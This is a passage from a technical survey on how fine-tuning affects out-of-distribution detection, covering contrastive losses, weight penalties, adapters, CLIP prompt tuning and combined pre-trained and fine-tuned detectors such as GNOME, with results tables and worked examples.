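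Later work has discussed MCL but hasn't measured the loss of features it was designed to prevent. The survey *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) presents MCL as a contrastive model tailored for anomaly detection, unlike CSI, whose features are task-agnostic. Keshtmand and colleagues cite it among methods that use labels in the contrastive loss, but don't test it. To measure the loss of features, someone would have to apply the same feature-based score to one SimCLR network before and after fine-tuning, using test images that include familiar classes with an unfamiliar appearance.

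## Limiting how far fine-tuning moves the features

Masked contrastive learning eliminates the cross-entropy stage. A less drastic remedy is to keep that stage but retain the contrastive loss, keep the weights close to their starting values, or freeze all but a few of them. None of these methods directly constrains the features of unfamiliar inputs, since no such inputs appear in training. Only a test of detection can show whether a method preserves the features a detector needs, and most research on gentler fine-tuning measures classification accuracy instead.

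### Keeping the contrastive loss during fine-tuning

A year before Cho and colleagues' paper, *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel and colleagues, 2020) combined contrastive pre-training with a fine-tuning stage that keeps the contrastive loss. The paper illustrates the idea with two classes of points in a plane that differ in their first coordinate. A classifier can ignore the second coordinate, and if it does, a point that is extreme only in that coordinate gets the same features as a familiar point. The contrastive loss keeps the features sensitive to both coordinates.

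Their encoder feeds two heads. A linear layer produces the logits for the cross-entropy loss, and a small two-layer network produces the vectors $z$ for the SimCLR loss. For the first 1,000 epochs, they train with the SimCLR loss alone. They then train for another 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, or 200 on CIFAR-100, with the sum

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{class}}, \qquad \lambda = 100.$$

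The cross-entropy term uses label smoothing. With ordinary labels, a network can always lower the loss by raising the correct logit, which spreads the features out. Smoothed labels set a finite target, so each class forms a tighter cluster. Meanwhile, the contrastive term pushes apart the images within each cluster.

The OOD score is the class-wise Mahalanobis score, with an extra term that lowers the score for widely spread classes. The encoder has 6,144 features and CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so each class's measured covariance matrix has no ordinary inverse. The score must therefore depend on some adjustment to the smallest variances, where a weakened signal is easiest to lose.

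These are the AUROCs, averaged over five runs, with the same encoder and score in both columns:

| ID data | OOD data | Cross-entropy only | Contrastive loss and label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 81.3% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 82.0% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.2% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 63.9% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 | 51.8% | 82.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 87.8% | 95.6% |

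With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the anomalies, the largest gain, 18 points, was on the images that a classifier most easily confuses with familiar ones. The network still confused pickup trucks and buses with the cars and trucks in its training data.

The improvement is smaller when compared with the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary classifier. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, Winkens and colleagues quote 77.1% for this baseline, only 1.2 points below their own method. Most of the 14-point gain on that pair therefore comes from fixing a score that works badly on cross-entropy features. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the softmax baseline is 86.4% and their method gains 6.5 points, but with a ResNet-50 three times the usual width. At the usual width, their method reached 89.8%.

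On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, label smoothing and the contrastive loss each raised AUROC from 81% to about 91% on their own, and together they raised it to 92.9%. Winkens and colleagues also measured how much an OOD image's rank among the familiar images varied from run to run. The standard deviation was 20.7 percentage points with cross-entropy alone and 10.6 with both methods added. They suggest that a supervised network learns task-agnostic features only by chance, so different runs miss different images. But label smoothing alone, which does nothing to encourage such features, reduced the standard deviation to below 13 points, so tighter clusters may explain most of the reduction.

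The experiments don't isolate the benefit of keeping the contrastive loss during fine-tuning, because the ablation removes it from both stages at once. A test of the weight $\lambda$ gives a hint:

| Weight of cross-entropy, $\lambda$ | CIFAR-10 as ID, CIFAR-100 as OOD | CIFAR-100 as ID, CIFAR-10 as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88.3% | 72.1% |
| 1 | 91.9% | 77.1% |
| 10 | 92.7% | 77.9% |
| 100 | 92.9% | 78.6% |
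| 1,000 | 92.9% | 77.9% |

AUROC rises and then levels off as cross-entropy comes to dominate the loss, whereas it should fall if the contrastive loss were preventing serious damage. This evidence is only suggestive, because the cross-entropy gradient shrinks once the network classifies its training images well, and even a small contrastive term can then matter. The results also lack a comparison with contrastive pre-training followed by cross-entropy alone. Cho and colleagues included that comparison in their ablation, where keeping the SimCLR loss added about one point.

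### A contrastive loss that tightens classes

Zhang, Hooi and colleagues (2021), in *Unleashing the Power of Contrastive Self-Supervised Visual Models via Contrast-Regularized Fine-Tuning*, add a contrastive loss to fine-tuning for almost the opposite reason. They too start from contrastively pre-trained networks, but their complaint about cross-entropy is that it leaves the images of one class too scattered. Their method, Core-tuning, adds a version of SupCon, in which images of the same class attract. For features of length 1 and equally common classes, they argue that minimising the SupCon loss amounts to minimising

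$$H(Z \mid Y) - H(Z),$$

where the entropy $H$ measures how spread out the features $Z$ are, and $H(Z \mid Y)$ is their spread within the classes $Y$. Core-tuning therefore works against the within-class variation that Cho and colleagues wanted to preserve.

Core-tuning concentrates on difficult pairs. For each image, it finds the least similar image of the same class and the most similar image of another class, and mixes their features to create a hard match. It also multiplies the loss for each match by $1-p$, where $p$ is the match's share of the softmax. Suppose one match has a share of 0.9 and another 0.1. Their ordinary losses are 0.105 and 2.30, a ratio of 22. Reweighting changes them to 0.0105 and 2.07, a ratio of almost 200. The loss therefore pulls hardest on images that look least like the rest of their class, such as the spotted dog on the sofa among black dogs on grass.

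Core-tuning works well for classification. Starting from a ResNet-50 pre-trained with MoCo-v2, it averaged 90.47% accuracy over nine image datasets, compared with 87.76% for ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues also tested segmentation, transfer to new visual domains and resistance to adversarial images, but not OOD detection, so their results don't show whether Core-tuning keeps the features that a detector uses. Its effect on detecting a new class could resemble SupCon's, which in the earlier tests ranged from a large gain on house numbers to a loss on closely related photographs.

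### Training the classification layer first

Kumar and colleagues (2022) traced much of the distortion in fine-tuning to the random weights of a new classification layer. The mechanism is easiest to follow in a purely linear network, where the encoder is a matrix $B$, the features are $Bx$ and the prediction is $v^\top Bx$. For the squared error, the gradient with respect to the encoder is

$$\nabla_B\, \tfrac{1}{2}(v^\top Bx - y)^2 = (v^\top Bx - y)\, v\, x^\top .$$

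The step moves the features along $v$, by an amount that depends on the prediction error. If $v$ is random, the error is large and the direction is arbitrary. Because of the factor $x^\top$, the step changes the features only along input directions that occur in training, so an input orthogonal to all of them keeps its old features.

For example, suppose the pre-trained encoder returns its two-number input unchanged. The only training input is $(1, 0)$ with target 1, and the classification layer starts at $v = (-0.5, 0.5)$. The prediction is −0.5, so the error is −1.5. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the features of the training input from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.925, 0.075)$, while an unfamiliar input $(0, 1)$ keeps the features $(0, 1)$. If training had first fitted only the classification layer, $v$ could have reached $(1, 0)$. The prediction would then be correct, and the encoder would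 not change.

Linear probing before fine-tuning trains the classification head while the encoder is frozen. When the encoder is then unfrozen, the remaining error still moves the features, but less than without this step and in more useful directions. The method limits distortion early in fine-tuning, but does not limit how much a long run of cross-entropy training can distort the features afterwards.

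Kumar and colleagues were concerned with accuracy under distribution shift. The classification layer adapts to the moved features of familiar inputs and is then applied to shifted inputs whose features did not move. The same mismatch can make anomaly detection harder or easier. In the example, the familiar features moved slightly towards the unfamiliar ones. If the classification layer had started at $(-0.5, -0.5)$, the familiar features would have moved to $(0.925, -0.075)$, away from the unfamiliar ones, and detection would have become easier.

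Papers often call accuracy under shift "OOD generalisation", which is easily confused with OOD detection. A classifier that labels 90 of 100 dog sketches correctly has high accuracy under shift, but that accuracy doesn't determine the sketches' OOD scores. The two goals can conflict if a detector is supposed to reject sketches. An encoder that gives sketches and photographs identical features would help the classifier, but the detector couldn't tell them apart. Linear probing before fine-tuning gave mixed results in Chen and colleagues' tests on RoBERTa, which did measure detection.

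### Penalties on distance and averages of weights

Another approach lets every weight change but charges for the distance. The L2-SP penalty adds to the training loss

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2,$$

where $\theta_0$ holds the pre-trained weights, $\theta$ the current ones, and $\beta$ sets the strength. To see its effect, consider a single weight $w$ that starts at $w_0$, and suppose the labels favour the value $w^*$ with a loss of $\frac{a}{2}(w-w^*)^2$. With the penalty, the best value is

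$$w = \frac{a\,w^* + \beta\,w_0}{a+\beta}.$$

If the loss on the labels is as sensitive to the weight as the penalty is, so that $a = \beta$, the weight moves halfway from $w_0$ to the value that best fits the labels. If the loss on the labels doesn't depend on the weight, $a$ is zero and the weight stays at $w_0$, whereas ordinary weight decay would shrink it to zero.

But holding such weights in place doesn't freeze the features they produce. Style features also depend on weights that matter for predicting the labels, and fine-tuning still changes those. A small change in an early layer can also have a large effect on later layers, but the penalty measures only the size of the change in the weights. Other methods, such as DELTA, penalise changes in the network's intermediate outputs instead. This is closer to what a detector needs, though these methods can compare the outputs only on the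 training images.

In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, L2-SP averaged 88.10% accuracy and DELTA 87.99%, slightly above the 87.76% of ordinary fine-tuning. They suspect that staying close to the pretrained network suits contrastive networks poorly because telling individual images apart is so different from classifying them. Their objection concerns accuracy, however, and a detector may need the features that are useless for predicting labels. Still, RecAdam, a similar method, did little for detection in Chen and colleagues' tests.

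Weight averaging waits until fine-tuning is over. It combines the pre-trained weights $\theta_0$ with the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$ into a single network:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1 .$$

In the earlier cartoon example, fine-tuning reduced the cartoon's normalised distance from 3.58 to 0.78. If the features changed in proportion to the weights, an equal average would have a style signal of 2.2, halfway between 4 and 0.4, and a spread of 0.55, halfway between 1 and 0.1. With the same noise of 0.5, the distance would be

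$$\frac{2.2}{\sqrt{0.55^2 + 0.5^2}} = 2.96 .$$

An equal average of the old and new weights would recover about three quarters of the lost distance. But real networks aren't linear in their weights, so the features of the averaged network can differ from the average of the features. Averaging would also lose part of what fine-tuning had gained on new classes. A user can try many values of $\alpha$ without retraining, but can't tell from accuracy on labelled data which one detects anomalies best.

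### Training only a few parameters

Low-rank adapters leave the pre-trained weight matrices frozen and learn a small correction to each. For a matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the fine-tuned layer uses

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $r$ is small. With $d = 768$ and $r = 8$, the correction has 12,288 trainable numbers, about 2% of the 589,824 in the full matrix. Training normally starts with $B$ at zero, so the first prediction uses the pre-trained features exactly.

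An adapter's low rank limits the number of directions in which a layer can change, but not the size of the change. Suppose $W_0$ passes every feature through unchanged and the unit vector $u$ is the style direction. Adding the correction $-0.9\,uu^\top$, which has the lowest possible rank of 1, shrinks the style signal tenfold. An adapter could therefore cause all the damage in the cartoon example. Whether training finds such a correction depends on the labels and the other weights, so a small number of trained parameters is not evidence that detection has survived.

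Prompt learning changes even less. Researchers mostly apply it to CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. CLIP's contrastive pre-training teaches it to match each image with its own caption and no other caption in the batch. It classifies a photograph by comparing the image's features with those of sentences such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest. Prompt learning replaces the words around the class name with trainable vectors and leaves both encoders frozen. It can't alter the image features, so a Mahalanobis or neighbour score that uses only those features gives the same result before and after training. Scores that compare the image with the class descriptions can change.

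Two such scores use the similarities differently. One is the maximum similarity, and the other, the maximum concept matching (MCM) score, is the largest value after applying a softmax to the similarities. Suppose one image has cosine similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 to three class descriptions, and another has 0.30, 0.29 and 0.29. Both have a maximum similarity of 0.30, but at a softmax temperature of 0.1, the first has an MCM score of 0.58 and the second 0.36. A third image with similarities of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10 has the same MCM score as the first but a lower maximum similarity.

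Ming and Li (2023), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, tuned CLIP with a few labelled images per class and concluded that the choice of score is essential. With a suitable score, prompt learning detected unfamiliar classes better than frozen CLIP did. The extended account in Ming's dissertation (2024), *Towards Reliable Foundation Models in the Open World*, shows a clear advantage for prompt learning on Caltech-101, a dataset of varied objects. When the ID classes were fine-grained and unlike the OOD classes, frozen CLIP was already nearly perfect with the maximum similarity, and the tuned models remained competitive. But most tuned models did much worse with the maximum softmax probability than with either similarity score, so someone who tested only the softmax score could wrongly blame the tuning.

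### Detection before and after tuning CLIP

Ming and Li's result covers the classes in the tuning data. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested a tuned model on other classes and styles. They tuned CLIP on four images from each of the thousand ImageNet classes. To test new classes, they gave the model other lists of class names, such as those of CIFAR-10, without further training. To test new styles, they kept the ImageNet class names but used sketches, artworks and other unusual pictures of those classes as the ID images, following the full-spectrum convention.

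Their starting point is NegLabel, a method for frozen CLIP that adds thousands of "negative labels", words far in meaning from the ID classes. The score is the share of the softmax that falls on the real classes. Zhu and colleagues' method, KR-NFT, learns to stretch and shift the text features, with one transformation for real classes and another for negative labels. Random crops that miss the labelled object serve as substitute OOD images. A penalty,

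$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{kr}} = \frac{1}{N+M}\sum_{i=1}^{N+M}\left(1 - c_i^\top c_i'\right),$$

keeps each tuned text feature $c_i'$ close in direction to the original $c_i$, for $N$ classes and $M$ negative labels. The following FPR95 values compare the method with frozen CLIP and with two earlier prompt-learning methods, LoCoOp and LAPT:

| Method | CLIP's text side | Tuned classes | New classes | New styles |
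|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | Frozen | 43.93% | 45.84% | 70.84% |
| LoCoOp | Learned prompts | 36.95% | 52.21% | 76.65% |
| NegLabel | Frozen | 25.40% | 35.82% | 30.26% |
| LAPT | Learned prompts | 23.40% | 40.43% | 44.90% |
| KR-NFT | Transformed features, with penalty | 22.79% | 34.99% | 28.13% |

LoCoOp does better than frozen CLIP with MCM on the classes it was tuned on, but worse on both kinds of new data. LAPT shows the same pattern compared with NegLabel. The decline on new lists of class names is more striking because the "new classes" are not entirely new, since ImageNet already includes many dogs, cats and trucks.

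The ablation comes close to a causal test because the image encoder was frozen throughout, so any damage must have come from the changed text features. On CIFAR-10, frozen CLIP with NegLabel had an FPR95 of 12.15%. A simple learned stretch and shift raised it to 26.08%, but barely changed the ImageNet figure, from 25.40% to 25.02%. Making the transformation depend on the image lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to 20.43%, and adding the penalty lowered it further to 11.86%. Training very few parameters was enough to cause the damage. A prompt-tuning baseline with about 2,000 trainable parameters had an FPR95 of 27.33% on CIFAR-10.

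However, the penalty raised the finished method's FPR95 on ImageNet from 19.08% to 22.79%, so a user who will only ever need the tuned classes may do better without it. Zhu and colleagues present both figures as results of their method in different comparisons, so no single setting gives the best numbers on both tuned and new classes. Tuning hardly helped with near-OOD images. On the *OpenOOD* near-OOD sets for ImageNet, FPR95 was 68.18% for frozen NegLabel and 67.24% after tuning.

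Their tables also include a fully fine-tuned CLIP image encoder, which had an average FPR95 of 69.61% on the four OOD sets when scored by maximum softmax probability. Frozen CLIP scored with MCM had 43.93% on the same sets. The gap suggests that full fine-tuning harms a contrastively pre-trained encoder, but part of it may come from the different scoring methods, since Ming found that the softmax score suits tuned models badly.

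### When a contrastive loss does the damage

Adding a contrastive loss was at worst unhelpful in the methods so far, but Reiss and Hoshen (2021), in *Mean-Shifted Contrastive Loss for Anomaly Detection*, found a setting in which it ruins good features. Their task is one-class detection, where only one class, such as aeroplanes, is normal. They start from a ResNet-152 trained to classify ImageNet with labels, so the features at risk are not contrastive. The score measures the similarity between a test image and its two nearest training images.

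Before adaptation, this detector averages an AUROC of 92.5% over the ten CIFAR-10 classes with Euclidean distance and 95.8% with cosine distance. Cosine distance ignores the length of the feature vector, which in an ImageNet classifier mostly reflects confidence. Reiss and Hoshen found that this length didn't separate normal images from anomalies, unlike the length of the contrastive outputs in CSI.

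An obvious way to adapt the features is the centre loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{center}}(x) = \lVert \phi(x) - c\rVert^2,$$

which draws the features $\phi(x)$ of normal images towards a fixed point $c$. If anomalies stay where they were, they become easier to detect. But an encoder that maps every image to $c$, anomalies included, also has a loss of zero, and its AUROC is 50%. Since training never shows the network an anomaly, nothing in the loss prevents this outcome.

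PANDA, which Reiss, Hoshen and two colleagues published in 2021, uses the centre loss and tries to avoid the collapse in two ways. One is early stopping, which ends training before the features have moved far. The other is elastic weight consolidation, a weighted version of the penalty in L2-SP:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2 .$$

$F_i$ estimates how strongly performance on the pre-training task depends on weight $i$. In the single-weight example with $a = \beta = 1$, a weight with $F_i = 1$ moves halfway to the value that is best for the new task, while a weight with $F_i = 100$ moves only about 1% of the way. The penalty protects the weights that mattered for classifying ImageNet, which is only an indirect guide to which weights matter for detecting anomalies. In Reiss and Hoshen's curves, PANDA without the penalty improves for a few epochs and then deteriorates.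 Elastic weight consolidation delays the deterioration but doesn't prevent it.

Replacing the centre loss with a contrastive loss made detection worse almost at once, whatever the temperature, although contrastive losses usually beat the centre loss when networks train from scratch. Detection got worse because the normal images, in this case aeroplanes, occupy a small patch of the sphere in ImageNet features, and the contrastive loss pushes them to spread over the whole sphere.

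An example with invented similarities shows how strong this pressure is. Take Reiss and Hoshen's settings, a batch of 64 images and a temperature of 0.25, and suppose that two views of the same aeroplane have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and views of different aeroplanes 0.8. The loss is 4.45. Making the two views identical would lower it only to 4.05. Spreading different aeroplanes apart until their similarity was 0 would lower it to 1.49, even if the two views of the same aeroplane stayed at 0.9. Training therefore mainly spreads the images apart, and anomalies no longer stand out from a compact group. This matches the similarities measured during training, when different images moved apart but views of the same image did not move closer together.

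Here the features spread out, while under the centre loss they shrink to a point. Reiss and Hoshen call the failure of detection "collapse" in both cases.

Their remedy is to measure angles from the centre of the normal images instead of from the origin. Let $c$ be the average of the pre-trained features after scaling each to length 1. The mean-shifted contrastive loss replaces each feature vector with

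$$\tilde{h} = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert} - c$$

and otherwise uses the standard formula. In the example, subtracting the centre turns the similarity of 0.8 between different aeroplanes into 0, and the similarity of 0.9 between two views into 0.5. The aeroplanes are already spread around their own centre, so there is little to gain from pushing them further apart. The loss starts at 2.89, and making the two views identical lowers it to 1.20. The easiest way to reduce the loss is now to make the features ignore cropping and recolouring. Moving away from the centre brings no reward either, because cosine similarity ignores the length of $\tilde{h}$.

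| Adaptation | Average AUROC on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| None, Euclidean distance | 92.5% |
| None, cosine distance | 95.8% |
| Centre loss (PANDA) | 96.2% |
| Centre loss based on angles | 96.8% |
| Mean-shifted contrastive loss | 97.2% |
| Mean-shifted loss and angular centre loss | 97.5% |

Switching to cosine distance, which requires no training, achieves most of PANDA's gain over the Euclidean baseline. The mean-shifted loss adds 1.4 points to the 95.8% reached with cosine distance. Its advantage is larger when the normal data covers several classes. With nine unlabelled CIFAR-10 classes as normal and the tenth as the anomaly, unadapted features with cosine distance reached 80.4%, PANDA 78.5% and the mean-shifted loss 85.3%. PANDA did worse than the unadapted features because it pulls all nine classes towards a single centre, which suits them badly.

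Good initial features can be a disadvantage for other losses too. CSI averaged 94.3% when trained from scratch and 89.5% when started from ImageNet features. Reiss and Hoshen attribute the drop to CSI's rotation task. Better features let the network recognise the orientation of anomalies as well as that of normal images, which removes the difference that the score relies on.

The mean shift helps only when the starting features are already good, since a centre computed from random features carries no information about the normal class. Even with the shift, the loss eventually ruins the features, though much more slowly than PANDA does. Reiss and Hoshen fine-tuned only the last two blocks of the ResNet-152 and stopped after 25 epochs. Choosing when to stop is harder outside a benchmark, because a user with only normal images can't compute an AUROC to see when it starts to fall.

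## Keeping the pre-trained model as a detector

Freezing the encoder protects a detector completely but usually makes the classifier worse. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) reports that the best classification layers trained on a frozen RoBERTa reached 61% accuracy after 100 epochs, while full fine-tuning reached 86% in 10. A system that can run two networks avoids this trade-off by using the fine-tuned one to label inputs and an unchanged copy of the pre-trained one to decide whether to accept them.

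### Data and cost

To set up the detector, the user runs the labelled ID training data through the frozen copy and computes a mean for each class and one shared covariance matrix. For RoBERTa-base, which has 768 features, each mean has 768 numbers and the matrix is 768 by 768. The user then sets the threshold using separate ID validation examples. This setup requires no OOD examples, and a nearest-neighbour score or a Mahalanobis score with one mean for all the data also requires no labels.

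Every input now passes through two networks of the same size, which roughly doubles the computation. The two passes can run in parallel, so the delay needn't double. If the user fine-tuned with low-rank adapters, switching them off restores the pre-trained network. Memory then has to hold only one full set of weights, but each input still takes two passes.

This arrangement also keeps the weaknesses of the pre-trained features. In Chen and colleagues' tests on text, pre-trained features detected new sources well but new classes badly, and fine-tuned features did the opposite. A user who doesn't know which kind of input to expect needs both sets of features.

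### How GNOME combines two distances

GNOME, Chen and colleagues' combined score, starts from two squared Mahalanobis distances to the nearest class centre, $M_{\mathrm{pre}}$ in the pre-trained features and $M_{\mathrm{ft}}$ in the fine-tuned ones. Each network has its own centres and covariance matrix. The raw distances aren't comparable, so GNOME standardises each one before averaging:

$$S_{\mathrm{GNOME}}(x) = -\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{M_{\mathrm{pre}}(x)-\mu_{\mathrm{pre}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{pre}}} + \frac{M_{\mathrm{ft}}(x)-\mu_{\mathrm{ft}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{ft}}}\right).$$

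Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each distance on ID validation texts. A standardised distance of 2 means that a text's distance is two standard deviations above that mean.

For example, take a classifier trained on articles from one newspaper. Suppose familiar articles have an average distance of 800 with a standard deviation of 100 in the pre-trained features, and 600 with a standard deviation of 200 in the fine-tuned ones. Two unfamiliar texts arrive:

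| Text | $M_{\mathrm{pre}}$ | $M_{\mathrm{ft}}$ | Standardised, pre-trained | Standardised, fine-tuned | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known topic, from a blog | 1,200 | 500 | 4.0 | −0.5 | 1.75 |
| New topic, same newspaper | 820 | 1,300 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 1.85 |

If the distances of familiar articles follow a bell curve, a threshold of 1.64 on either standardised distance accepts 95% of them. At that threshold, the pre-trained model alone would miss the new topic, and the fine-tuned model alone would miss the blog post. If the two distances are independent, their average varies less than either one, so GNOME's threshold is only 1.16, and it rejects both texts. Even if the distances were perfectly correlated, the threshold would be 1.64 and GNOME would still reject both.

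Averaging the raw distances would have missed the blog post. Its average distance is 850, below the threshold of 884 that accepts 95% of familiar articles, because the fine-tuned distance varies more and dominates the average.

GNOME can also catch a text that both models miss. A text that scores 1.4 on both scales passes each model's own test, but its average exceeds GNOME's threshold of 1.16. GNOME can also miss a text that the pre-trained model alone would catch. A text that scores 2.0 in the pre-trained features and 0 in the fine-tuned ones averages 1.0, so GNOME accepts it.

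### What the combination gained

These are average FPR95 values on Chen and colleagues' eight pairs of datasets, all with RoBERTa-base and the Mahalanobis distance:

| Detector | Passes | Non-semantic shift | Semantic shift | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 1 | 29.90% | 70.68% | 50.29% |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 80.95% | 33.89% | 57.42% |
| Fine-tuned with margin loss | 1 | 51.68% | 37.57% | 44.63% |
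| Two fine-tuned models | 2 | 81.35% | 30.82% | 56.09% |
| Five fine-tuned models | 5 | 80.64% | 30.11% | 55.35% |
| GNOME | 2 | 36.88% | 36.12% | 36.50% |

Combining two fine-tuned models trained with different random seeds takes as much compute as running GNOME but barely improves on a single fine-tuned model, and combining five does little better. The fine-tuned models have all lost much the same information, so combining them can't restore it. GNOME's gain comes from the difference between its two networks.

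GNOME does worse than the better single model by seven points under non-semantic shift and by two under semantic shift. With Wikipedia comments as the ID data, it wrongly accepts 85.88% of tweets, compared with 73.65% for the pre-trained model. It also wrongly accepts 63.25% of AGNews articles on unfamiliar topics. GNOME beats both single models when the OOD texts come from different tasks, so that topic and source change together. Its FPR95 is then 13.02%, compared with 17.90% for the pre-trained features and 32.29% for the fine-tuned ones.

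The margin loss was the strongest alternative to GNOME that needs only one network. Chen and colleagues tested it on SST-2 against IMDB, a pair that the margin loss paper had left out, and found that it lowered FPR95 from 91.28% to 32.61%. SupCon lowered it only to 88.05%, while GNOME reached 0.04%.

Without standardisation, GNOME's FPR95 rose from 36.88% to 44.00% under non-semantic shift and fell from 36.12% to 33.32% under semantic shift. This fits the newspaper example if the fine-tuned distances vary more. Taking the larger of the two standardised distances instead of their average was one or two points worse under both kinds of shift.

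Combining the features themselves did much worse. When Chen and colleagues concatenated or averaged the two feature vectors and computed one distance, FPR95 under semantic shift rose by about 20 points, with only a slight gain elsewhere. If the two sets of features were uncorrelated and agreed on the nearest class, the squared distance for the concatenated vector would be the sum of the two separate distances. The unstandardised sum did well under semantic shift, so the trouble with concatenation must come from correlations between the networks, disagreement about the nearest class, or the difficulty of estimating a covariance matrix with four times as many entries.

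GNOME's performance depends on the quality of the pre-trained features. Its average FPR95 was 50.98% with BERT-base, whose pre-trained features are worse at detecting new sources, and 44.92% with RoBERTa-large. Both figures are still at least eight points better than either single model achieved with the same network.

### Other ways to compare before and after

*CORE* (2026) also standardises two scores and adds them, but takes both from one network. One is the energy score, and the other is a cosine similarity computed from the part of the features orthogonal to the part that determines confidence. This takes a single pass through the network, but it can use only the information that training left in the features. *CORE* describes the sum as an "or" that rejects an input if either score is abnormal. As the newspaper example shows, the sum does this only when the abnormal score is extreme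 enough to outweigh a normal one.

For models that generate text, the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a score that compares the probabilities a fine-tuned model and its pre-trained version assign to the same text. Suppose a familiar request has a log-probability of −40 under the fine-tuned model and −60 under the pre-trained one, while an unrelated but very common sentence has −35 and −33. The fine-tuned model alone would rate the common sentence as more familiar. Subtracting the pre-trained log-probability removes the part of the score that only reflects how common a text is in general, which leaves 20 for the request and −2 for the common sentence.

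Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Similarity*, combine frozen and adapted versions of CLIP. Their method, MM-Log, has frozen image features $z_0$ and class descriptions $t_0$ alongside adapted versions $z_a$ and $t_a$, all of length 1. The logit for each class is the sum of the four possible similarities,

$$(z_0 + z_a)^\top (t_0 + t_a) \;\leq\; 4\cos\frac{\alpha_z}{2}\cos\frac{\alpha_t}{2},$$

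where $\alpha_z$ and $\alpha_t$ are the angles by which adaptation has turned the image and text features. An OOD score based on energy then uses these logits. The idea is that an unfamiliar image may fool the adapted features through some shortcut, but is less likely to match the frozen ones as well.

The bound only weakly supports this idea. If adaptation turns the image features by 60° and leaves the text features unchanged, the maximum drops from 4 to 3.46. Four similarities of 0.3 add up to only 1.2, so the lower maximum wouldn't affect them. Disagreement also identifies unfamiliar images only if adaptation moves their features further than those of familiar images. In the small linear network described earlier, only the familiar input moved. MM-Log reduces this risk by training on the combined logits, which encourages the adapted features of familiar images to stay close to the frozen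 class descriptions. Tamang and colleagues report that MM-Log outperforms strong CLIP-based detectors on both near-OOD and far-OOD images.

### Language models that need no fine-tuning

Uppaal and colleagues asked whether detecting anomalies in text requires fine-tuning. They compared frozen RoBERTa-base with three versions fine-tuned for ten epochs. One used cross-entropy, and another combined cross-entropy with SupCon. The third used task-adaptive pre-training, which continued RoBERTa's training to predict hidden words on the task's own texts before fine-tuning with cross-entropy.

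In seven of their nine tests, the ID data was 20 Newsgroups and the OOD texts came from other datasets: film reviews, news, image captions, requests to a dialogue system and sentence pairs for testing logical inference. The eighth set IMDB reviews against SST-2 reviews, and the ninth held out some topics of the News Category dataset. The table gives FPR95 with the Mahalanobis score:

| Training | 20 Newsgroups, average of seven OOD sets | IMDB against SST-2 | Held-out news topics |
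|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-trained) | 0.2% | 0.4% | 93.9% |
| Cross-entropy | 19.2% | 61.8% | 46.7% |
| Task-adaptive pre-training | 20.0% | 68.3% | 50.2% |
| SupCon and cross-entropy | 18.5% | 80.0% | 46.7% |

The frozen model detected anomalies almost perfectly when they came from a different source, but it was almost useless when only the topic differed. Whether the model was fine-tuned mattered far more than which loss was used. Uppaal and colleagues report identical cross-entropy and SupCon figures for held-out topics on every measure, so one row may be a copying error.

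The seven newsgroup tests were easy, partly because most of the OOD texts are much shorter than newsgroup posts. IMDB reviews are nearly as long, and they were the only set on which the frozen model made any mistakes. But it accepted just 1.2% of them, so length can't have been its only cue.

Uppaal and colleagues also measured angles between features. In the frozen model, the centres of the newsgroup classes were 1.5° apart, and posts lay 4.3° from their own centre on average. The whole dataset formed one tight cluster, well away from other sources. After one epoch of cross-entropy training, the centres were 91° apart and posts lay 19.6° from their own centre. Texts from other sources now tended to fall between the class clusters, where they were harder to distinguish from scattered newsgroup posts. The same change helped to separate familiar from unfamiliar articles on the held-out news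 topics, where the two had overlapped in the frozen model.

Fine-tuning for fewer epochs harms detection less. Against one of the inference datasets, AUROC was 100% before fine-tuning, 95.5% after one epoch that followed task-adaptive pre-training, and 91.9% after ten. Uppaal and colleagues therefore recommend early stopping when one network must both classify inputs and detect anomalies. But fine-tuning improved detection on the held-out topics.

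### Frozen features in 2026

*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tested whether frozen networks newer than RoBERTa, which dates from 2019, also work on near-OOD inputs. It examined 59 pairings of a pre-trained network with a detection task, 51 with images and eight with text, and used no class labels.

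They compared two very different detectors. The first was the single-cloud Mahalanobis distance. The second, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on the ID features. The diffusion model estimates the score $s(z)$, the direction in which the density of familiar features rises fastest, and ReSCOPED computes

$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert s(z)\rVert^2}{-\mathrm{Tr}\,\nabla_z s(z)}.$$

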